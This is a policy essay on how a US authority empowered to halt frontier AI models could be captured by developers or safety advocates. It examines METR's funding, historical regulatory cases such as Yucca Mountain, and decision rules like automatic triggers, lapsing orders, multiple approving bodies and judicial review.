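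Tallinn's tie is easier to document. He directs much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists among its supporters. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, which copies the fund's records, shows a 2025 grant from him of $120,000, plus $428,000 in matching money. The total of $548,000 is less than 1% of METR's $71 million in recent commitments.

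Even if Gyges is right about the RAND money, Anthropic's share price could have only a small effect on METR's budget by this route. If a severe report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, and the donor held only Anthropic shares and reduced all its grants by the same proportion, METR would lose $1 million of the $10 million, or about 1.4% of what it had raised. If the donor took offense and stopped giving, METR would lose 14%. The donor's opinion of the report therefore matters more than the share price, and a donor who fears extinction might welcome a severe report about Anthropic.

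METR received a large early grant of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its current supporters also include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

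Some of the money is harder to trace. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists three sources of grants to METR in 2024: the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Open Philanthropy had given the Alignment Research Center about $1.5 million in 2022, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached METR indirectly. The other two sources pass on other people's donations, and the original donors do not appear in a list of grants.

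Critics have also missed some investors among METR's donors. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, most large foundations will probably own a few through ordinary funds. A rule against any donor who holds Anthropic shares would soon leave METR with hardly any large donors. It would be more practical to limit donors who have a substantial part of their wealth in the shares, and to publish their names.

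The second premise fits other organisations better than it fits METR. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support us* page, although it also receives money from Google. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the funding for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as of 2025, though the centre says donors have no control over its reporting. One grantmaker can therefore fund an investigator of an incident, the researchers who supply the statistics and some of the journalists who cover the incident, even if it never tells any of them what to conclude.

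Stan expects the next wave of this money to come after the AI companies list their shares. A foundation can then sell its Anthropic shares, after which it no longer gains when the company does. The sale would weaken the charge that the movement serves Anthropic, but it would also give the movement more money to pursue its own cause.

### METR's defence

METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She acknowledged at the time that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Its policy is now to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

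Gyges replies that tokens are worth money too, since they are the companies' main product. He does not suggest that METR would resell them. METR's reliance on the tokens is best understood as access dependence, because METR could buy more tokens if it lost them but could not buy access to an unreleased model.

Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they judge. METR can meet this requirement even when one of its funders has billions of dollars in Anthropic, because the funder's shares do not belong to METR. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be especially useful for checking social ties, which no grant database records.

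METR has also denied seeking an auditor's role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said its top priority was developing the science of evaluations, and that governments or other evaluators could use its methods. But it said that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and that it was "excited about taking more steps in this direction". METR did not ask for the power to halt anything, although an evaluator's warning could lead to a halt under both the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft.

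Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* quotes Chris Painter, METR's president, as saying the group is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". But the public cannot vote METR's leaders out and no legislature sets its budget, so he is describing a purpose more than a form of accountability. This arrangement is acceptable for a research group that publishes its evidence, but less so for a body whose warning could cost a company billions.

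### Fellows in Congress

Critics had made a similar charge about congressional staff in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the programme, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw legislators' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that licences for advanced models, which many in the network favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon denied that it was pushing an agenda.

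That December, Politico found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so they accept free experts from whoever offers them, whether the safety movement or industry.

Congress did not pass a licensing law. The movement may have had more influence on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

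Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is weak evidence of capture. The funders clearly intended to get their concerns taken seriously, but a duty to report large training runs is a modest rule, and nobody has shown that it went against the public interest. The order is no longer in force, yet California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use its figure. Advisers can therefore have a lasting effect on the law without controlling anyone's vote.

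### For Anthropic, or against every developer

Sacks and Bass describe a network that serves Anthropic, while the four-premise argument describes one that serves a cause that would also be bad for Anthropic. People often make both charges at once, but an authority influenced on Anthropic's behalf would make different decisions from one influenced on behalf of the cause.

| What happens | An authority that serves Anthropic | An authority that serves the cause |
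|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model and a rival's fail the same test | Halts only the rival's | Halts both |
| Only Anthropic's model crosses the threshold | Finds a reason to wait | Halts it |
| Anthropic fixes the fault that led to a halt | Lifts the halt quickly | Asks for more proof |
| A rival's open-weight model crosses the threshold | Halts its release | Halts its release |

Hostility to open models, the last row, would not distinguish between the two charges, although critics often cite it as proof of the first. The most informative cases are those in which Anthropic is ahead of everyone else, because its commercial interest then conflicts with the safety cause.

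No such authority exists yet, but the movement's behaviour so far fits the second charge better. METR has published damaging findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. Calvin and Mowshowitz, who both want stronger AI safety laws, were among the harshest critics of the AEGIS draft. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round, but in 2023 he signed an open letter asking every developer to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. Some campaigners consider Anthropic especially harmful. In a debate that Albergotti describes, the commentator Liron Shapira called the company arguably the worst offender at making a dangerous technology look manageable, though he accepted that its employees are sincerely worried. Infobae found no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that the two coordinate their strategies.

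A subtler bias in Anthropic's favour could still exist, because evaluators may trust the company whose staff they know best. Counting verdicts would rarely reveal it. Suppose METR gave three severe verdicts in ten reviews of Anthropic and seven in ten reviews of OpenAI. Even if it treated them identically and their models were equally dangerous, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. OpenAI's models might also be more dangerous. An authority could learn more by giving the same test results to two groups of evaluators and telling only one group which developer they came from. Experienced evaluators might recognise a model from its style, so this would work better for monitoring logs and test scores than for conversations.

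### Yucca Mountain

Critics have accused at least one American safety regulator of putting a cause ahead of the law. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for permanent storage of highly radioactive waste. In 2008 the Energy Department applied to build the facility, and the law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) three years to decide, with a possible one-year extension. Barack Obama opposed the project during his presidential campaign, and Harry Reid of Nevada, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, had fought it for decades. Gregory Jaczko, a physicist who had worked for Reid, joined the commission in 2005 with Reid's backing, and Obama made him chairman in 2009.

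The Energy Department tried to withdraw its application in March 2010. A licensing board within the NRC refused that June, because the law did not permit it. In October Jaczko nevertheless told the staff to begin closing down their review. He relied on the budget the agency had proposed for the new year, which Congress had not passed. The staff had nearly finished a report on whether the site could hold the waste safely, and they did not publish it.

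The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2011 that Jaczko had not been fully open with his fellow commissioners about his intentions, but that his instruction was within his budget powers. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled, two to one, that the commission was breaking the law by not continuing the review while it still had at least $11.1 million that Congress had provided for it. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought this was too little money to achieve anything useful. The staff completed their report by early 2015. They concluded that the design would meet the safety requirements after the repository was closed, but did not recommend approval because the Energy Department lacked the necessary land and water rights.

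If the statute defines the public interest, policy did shift away from it, and Jaczko's intent is fairly clear. But the people with the most influence were an elected president and a senator defending his state, and both had openly opposed the project. Anti-nuclear groups welcomed the result, but there is little evidence that they caused it. Given the court's ruling, the episode is best described as political control that went beyond what the law allowed, rather than as lawful policy.

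The NRC's treatment of reactors is a better test of advocacy capture, because anti-nuclear campaigners cared about them at least as much. In February 2012 it voted four to one to approve construction of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first it had approved since 1978. Jaczko dissented because he wanted a binding promise that the plant would adopt the safety changes required after the Fukushima disaster. By then all four of his colleagues, two Democrats and two Republicans, had complained to the White House about how he ran the agency, and he left that summer. In 2019 he wrote that nuclear power should be banned. Even if he already believed that in 2012, the commission was not captured, because he was outvoted.

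Nobody could build the Yucca Mountain repository without a licence, so Jaczko could delay it by closing the licence review. The Civil Aeronautics Board could likewise keep out new airlines by doing nothing. The same tactic would fail under the FRONTIER Act, because safety advocates would have to get an order issued and then defend it with evidence.

### Where the usual replies fail

Defenders of safety advocates point out that worrying about catastrophe would be the authority's job, and that inspectors' fear of plane crashes doesn't make the FAA captured. This is a good answer to the claim that concern about extinction proves bias, but it fails if officials ignore other considerations the law tells them to weigh, such as the benefits that verifiers must count under the FRONTIER Act. A needless halt can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying a medical discovery, but the people who would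 have benefited will never know it and so won't complain. An authority staffed only by people who worry about one kind of harm could make this mistake for years without noticing.

Another reply is that developers have far more money. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that Google and Meta launched a super PAC, a political fund with no limit on its spending, for California alone. A national super PAC called Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. That is about 40 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows. This gap makes capture by industry more likely than capture by advocates, but it does not rule out the latter, because a few well-placed advisers cost much less than an election campaign. Some of the safety movement's largest donors also own shares in Anthropic, so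 the two sources of money overlap.

Different interests could capture different parts of the same authority. Safety advocates might dominate the technical office that assesses models, while developers influence the Secretary who decides whether to act. The office would send alarming referrals, and the Secretary would routinely dismiss them, whether the warnings were exaggerated or justified. Each side could then cite real evidence that the other had captured the authority.

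The last common reply is that expertise clusters in every new field. People who thought AI might be catastrophic were the first to study how to test for that danger, so naturally they now know the most about it. Barnes told Business Insider that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, which suggests that there is no large pool of neutral experts. But people who share an outlook can still make the same mistakes, however innocently they came to share it. Suppose five officials vote on an unnecessary halt, and each has a 30% chance of supporting it. A majority will support it about 16% of the time if they reason independently, but 30% of the time if they all rely on the same assumptions and reach the same answer.

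The reply also weakens with time. An authority that opened next year would have little choice but to recruit from METR, Redwood and the developers. Ten years later, universities and other industries would have had time to train people, so the field's novelty would no longer explain hiring mostly from organisations with the same few donors.

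## Decision rules that limit the damage from capture

An authority that recruits from a few developers and a few safety groups will probably employ some officials who lean towards one side. Congress can limit the harm these officials do by setting rules for what starts a halt, what happens if officials do nothing, who else has to agree and who sees the reasons. Most of these rules make capture by one side less damaging, but they make capture by the other side more damaging or slow the authority down.

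### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A discretionary trigger lets officials decide whether to order a halt once a model meets the statute's conditions, while an automatic trigger requires the halt without anyone's decision. Discretion lets officials respond to circumstances Congress did not foresee, but it also gives developers a chance to persuade them not to order a halt.

The American savings and loan crisis shows the danger of giving regulators discretion. In 1987, federal examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government seize Lincoln Savings, a California lender with risky investments. Its owner, Charles Keating, had raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five senators, who met the regulators about his case. The examiners' agency later took the case away from its San Francisco office, and the government did not seize Lincoln until 1989. Lincoln's failure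 cost taxpayers around $3 billion. It is hard to prove that the senators caused the delay, but they would have had much less to ask for if the law had required a seizure.

In 1991, Congress adopted a rule of this kind for banks. Once a bank's tangible equity (roughly, its owners' own money) falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator has 90 days to put it under government control. To do anything else, including waiting, the regulator must document why that would work better and get the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's agreement.

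The rule did not prevent heavy losses after 2008. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is already in trouble. An automatic trigger needs a reliable measure, and no measure of a frontier model's danger is as settled as bank capital. Such a trigger would also halt a careful developer when a careless rival was about to overtake it, even if the halt increased the danger.

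An automatic trigger also moves lobbying to the drafting stage. Suppose a developer expects five halts over the life of a law, each costing it $4 billion. Persuading an official once saves it $4 billion, while securing a trigger that none of its models meets saves it $20 billion. Congress at least drafts statutes in public, where opponents can object, and a developer writing rules years ahead cannot be sure which company they will affect.

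The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who need not act on a verifier's referral. The department might try to bind itself by regulation to order a halt in defined cases, but it is unclear how far an agency can do this. Joshua Feinzig asks whether an agency can require itself to act where Congress only permitted it to, in an article whose abstract appears in Deacon (2026), *Ad Law Reading Room*. Even if it can, a later Secretary could repeal the regulation.

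Amodei's proposed speed limit, a wait of some 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability, is closer to an automatic trigger. If the agency could extend the wait but not shorten it, a captured agency would still have to enforce the minimum. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version, during which its staff can still use the model for security and safety research if the company has cleared it for internal use. But somebody has to decide what counts as a large jump, and a developer could avoid the wait by persuading them that its new model was only a small advance.

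Congress could combine the two approaches by copying the exception in the bank rule. A verifier's referral would start a 30-day halt unless the Secretary published reasons for refusing it and a second official agreed. This would make it much harder to ignore a warning quietly. But it would also give developers more reason to influence the verifiers, whom they choose and pay.

### What happens when nobody acts

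Every halt needs a default for what happens if officials make no further decision. If the halt expires unless they renew it, delay and timidity favour the developer, whereas if it lasts until they lift it, delay favours people who want AI development to slow down.

The FRONTIER Act's halts lapse. A provisional order and one final order cover 135 days, so a halt lasting a full year would need three more final orders, each with a fresh finding. Suppose the danger continues all year and officials correctly renew the halt 80% of the time. The chance of three renewals in a row is

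0.8³ ≈ 51%

Officials who make the right decision four times out of five would end the halt too early in about half of the cases where it should last a full year. If a developer had captured them and they renewed the halt only 20% of the time, the chance of it lasting a full year would be less than 1%.

Suppose instead that a halt lasts until officials lift it, and that they review it every three months. If officials have a 20% chance of wrongly keeping the halt at each review after the danger has passed, they will prolong it by an average of a quarter of a review period, or about three weeks. If safety advocates have captured the officials and raised that chance to 90%, the average delay will be nine periods, or more than two years.

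Whether halt orders should lapse therefore depends on which kind of capture is more likely and how much harm each mistake would do. Developers have more money and more to lose from any particular halt, so there is reason to worry more about halts that end too early. But an indefinite halt is a severe penalty to impose on a company based on evidence that may be months old. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that the Secretary rescind an order once the risk has passed would matter even more if orders did not lapse.

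A modest change would remove much of the advantage of inaction. Congress could keep the expiry dates but require the Secretary to publish a decision, with reasons, before an order lapsed. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the order would continue for another 30 days, once only. Officials could still end a justified halt, but not just by missing the deadline.

### One body or two

A second body can act as an additional veto or as an additional chance to order a halt. Suppose each of two independent bodies wrongly refuses a needed halt 30% of the time and wrongly orders an unneeded one 10% of the time. If both must agree, a needed halt goes ahead only when neither refuses, so the chance that they block it is

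1 − 0.7² = 51%

Two bodies that decide independently might each refuse a needed halt 30% of the time and order an unneeded one 10% of the time. If either can order a halt alone, a needed halt is blocked only when both refuse, which happens 0.3², or 9%, of the time. Requiring both to agree is better at preventing unneeded halts. When no halt is needed, that rule produces one 0.1², or 1%, of the time, compared with 1 − 0.9², or 19%, if either body can act alone.

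| Rule | Needed halt blocked | Unneeded halt ordered | Needed halt blocked if a developer controls one body | Unneeded halt ordered if advocates control one body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 30% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two must agree | 51% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Either of two can act | 9% | 19% | 30% | 100% |
| Two of three must agree | 22% | 3% | 51% | 19% |

In the last two columns, a body controlled by a developer is assumed always to refuse a halt, and one controlled by advocates always to order it. If either of two bodies can order a halt, a developer cannot block it by capturing one, but advocates who capture one can halt anything. If both must agree, advocates need more than one captured body to order a halt, but a developer can block any halt by capturing one. Requiring a majority of three bodies leads to fewer mistaken halts and fewer mistaken refusals than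 relying on one body, and it limits the damage from either kind of capture, but it needs three sets of people who can judge a frontier model.

To choose between the two-body rules, let q be the share of cases that need a halt, M the loss from missing a needed halt and F the loss from ordering an unneeded one. Letting either body act adds 18 percentage points of unneeded halts but removes 42 points of missed ones, so it is better if

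0.42qM > 0.18(1 − q)F

In the earlier example, missing a needed halt cost the public $5 billion and ordering an unneeded one cost $2.5 billion. With those losses, letting either body act is better if more than about 18% of cases need a halt. If missing a needed halt costs $50 billion, that threshold falls to about 2%. A verifier would usually have referred the cases already, so the share that need a halt could well be above both thresholds.

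All of this assumes that the two bodies make their mistakes independently. If they read the same evidence from the same developer and always reach the same answer, they block a needed halt 30% of the time under either rule, and the second body adds only expense. The rule also makes no difference if one interest has captured both bodies, since a developer could then block every halt, or advocates could order any halt. A second body is worth having only if capturing it takes separate effort, so it needs its own staff, budget and access to the model.

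A second agency with the power to order a halt also needs to answer to a different boss, which has become harder to arrange. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials. Congress could let both the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security order a halt, for example by combining the FRONTIER Act with the AI Kill Switch Act. But a developer that persuaded the President could then keep both departments from doing so. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be even less independent, because the Secretary would appoint and could dismiss that official.

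State attorneys general answer to their own voters, so Congress could let them ask the federal court for a short halt after a verifier's referral. This would make federal inaction much less decisive, but it would also give many ambitious politicians a chance to attract attention. If 20 of them each had an independent 2% chance of making an unjustified request in a given case, the chance of at least one would be 33%, and the judge would have to reject any such requests.

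A halt also needs somebody to enforce it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could sue a developer that disobeyed an order, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk. A developer whose model earned $2 billion a month would make about $66 million a day, so it could pay the maximum daily penalty for one violation and still profit. Prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations are a stronger deterrent, but they depend on prosecutors. An Attorney General who never went to court could make the Secretary's halt ineffective.

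### Asking a judge first

The AEGIS draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge, so both bodies would have to agree. Federal judges are a good choice of second body in one respect. They have life tenure, so a developer can offer them very little and a president cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling.

This protects a developer from a halt that officials order out of spite or under pressure from campaigners. It doesn't help when officials should ask for a halt but don't, because the case never reaches a judge. Judges also depend on other people to explain the evidence. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be the evaluator, whom the developer would probably have picked.

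Anthropic's Cimino says the aim is for a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first and let the company contest this in court afterwards.

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Secretary can ask a district court to stop imminently dangerous work. The court can grant a temporary order for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to ask for an order, endangered workers can sue to make the Secretary do so. A similar provision in the AEGIS draft would let a judge correct inaction as well as overreach. Congress would have to decide who could sue, since a model may endanger everybody.

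The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first, but a developer usually can't sue until there is a final order, which could take 45 days. The suspension of Fable and Mythos shows why that is too long. Even assuming the suspension was justified, Bullock (2026) objects in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government scrambled to use powers nobody had designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. A five-day limit would have required the Commerce Department to defend its 12 June order before a judge by about 17 June. Instead, Anthropic got the order lifted on 30 June after private talks with the government.

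A rule that let the Secretary act at once but required a judge's approval within five days would keep most of the speed and protection. If the halt was needless, the company would still lose five days of business, and the judge would have to rule on a difficult technical question in a week. A judge who was unsure might defer to the government, or to the company's better-paid experts.

### Reasons, refusals and dissents

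Published reasons help outsiders tell a mistaken decision from a captured one, because they can compare the stated danger and costs with their own estimates. The June suspension gave them little to compare. The Cato Institute complained that the administration had effectively forced the models to shut down "without any public explanation". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department said it reserved the right to reconsider when it lifted the controls, that members of both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology company had sued.

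The White House's pressure on OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 also ended in informal negotiation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Presidential regulation is also easier to capture, because a company that gets what it wants in a private conversation leaves little evidence.

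The authority should publish its refusals as well as its orders. If it had to answer each referral within, say, two weeks, a series of poorly justified refusals would form the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require as evidence of capture. Some reasons would have to stay secret for a time, because a full account of how a model could help attackers would itself help them. The GAO could read the secret versions and report to Congress on whether the published summaries were fair. The FRONTIER Act already gives the GAO the related task of reporting annually on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

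Dissents are useful because they come from people who have seen the confidential evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act only one person decides, so nobody can dissent. A commission of five could publish a minority's reasons, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when Jaczko voted against the Vogtle reactors. But a commission takes longer to decide, and the President can now dismiss a troublesome member. The Act could instead require the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary has to consult, to send Congress a written recommendation. An official who serves at the Secretary's pleasure might hesitate to disagree on paper, so it would help to let career staff send recommendations too, since the Secretary cannot dismiss them as easily.

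All these requirements have drawbacks. In a 2019 article, Nick Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, called the American faith in them a "procedure fetish." Lindsey's *Nick Bagley on why we can't have nice things* credits the article with influencing a national debate about why government struggles to do what it promises. Bagley argued that procedures do less to prevent capture than lawyers assume and can make it worse. Each added step gives a well-funded company another chance to delay or sue. His point is strongest for steps that officials must complete before a halt starts. A duty to explain a refusal doesn't delay anything, so Congress can impose it more safely.

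### Giving outsiders a seat

Even published reasons come from the authority itself. In *Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to the relationship between a regulator and a company. They would give a public-interest group three things:

1. All the information that the regulator has.
2. A seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
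3. The same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep cooperation between regulators and companies. A company that fixes problems in return for lenient treatment may be safer than one that fights every inspection. But such bargains depend on trust, which also makes capture possible, and an outsider cannot easily tell a good bargain from a corrupt one. A group that sees both the evidence and the bargain can tell the difference and go to court if the regulator gives too much away, so the company has to win over the group as well as the regulator.

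A developer might also capture the group that monitors the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making that role contestable, so that other groups can compete for it and have the information to expose a group that has become too lenient. Suppose four groups each have an independent 30% chance of being under a developer's influence. The chance that all four are is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all four depend on the same donor and would yield together, the chance is 30%, and competition adds no protection.

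Competition for the role is a weaker safeguard against excessive zeal. A group may win the role by promising to fight hardest, and one zealous group with a right to sue can tie up a harmless model in litigation for months. The organisations best able to use the role today are close to the AI safety movement, so tripartism could strengthen the network that critics already distrust. Congress could open the contest to consumer groups, trade unions, scientific societies and people who build open models, though some of them would need public money to hire engineers.

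Ayres and Braithwaite wanted information to circulate widely, but information about an unreleased model could help a thief or a foreign government. If each of five groups had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. A safer rule would let each group nominate two or three people with security clearance who could read everything, but only on the authority's premises. They could tell their groups that they disagreed with a decision, though not always why. This would give up some of the openness that lets rival groups check each other.

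There is a precedent for letting people at risk halt an activity. In the Australian state of Victoria, elected workplace safety representatives can direct work to stop if it poses an immediate threat and they cannot agree with the employer on what to do. The representatives face the risk themselves, so they know about it and have a strong motive to act, and their co-workers can vote them out. But no group has a comparable claim to represent everyone a frontier model could harm.

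American policy is far from tripartism. One nonprofit had to sue for records of what it calls the "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AEGIS draft, as reported, would give such a group a seat or let it force a decision on a halt. Giving these groups the right to see the verifier's referral and to ask a judge to order a response would be a cautious first step.

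### Continuous supervision and competing private bodies

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills proposes that supervisors monitor each developer continuously, as bank supervisors do, with broad rights to information. They could prohibit or delay a model's deployment, require changes or reverse a release. Continuous supervision suits a technology whose dangers can appear between releases, and supervisors with wide discretion are hard to deceive with rehearsed answers. But that discretion also makes capture harder to detect. Supervisors do much of their work through confidential requests and informal pressure, so one who is lenient with a developer may never make a decision that anyone could publish or appeal.

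Besides rotation and cooling-off periods, Wills suggests overlapping supervisory agencies, reviews by other organisations and a devil's advocate assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Overlap helps against industry capture only if each agency can act alone. If every agency had to agree, each extra one would give a developer another place to block a halt. A devil's advocate requires few resources, but colleagues may learn to ignore an objection that they know somebody had to make. Separating the team that follows a developer from the people who decide on a halt would also help. The decision-makers would know the company less well, but they would have less reason to protect their relationship with it.

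*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that competing private bodies set standards for AI developers. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one of them in exchange for protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball considers a central regulator a poor choice, partly for reasons of political economy. Under his scheme, a developer that captured one body would not control the standards of the others.

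A developer needs only one certificate, so it could shop for the most lenient body. This is the either-can-act rule applied to approvals, so each extra body makes a wrongful approval more likely. Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom have to overcome this problem. Congress could reverse the effect by requiring a second certificate from a body that the developer did not choose.

Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expected an unwelcome ruling could also leave and give up its protection from lawsuits. That might be a serious loss for a company selling to millions of customers. It would matter much less to one that planned to use a model only internally, because it would have no customers to misuse it. Ball's bodies could supply evidence to a pause authority, but a separate public body would still need the power to stop a developer that had left.
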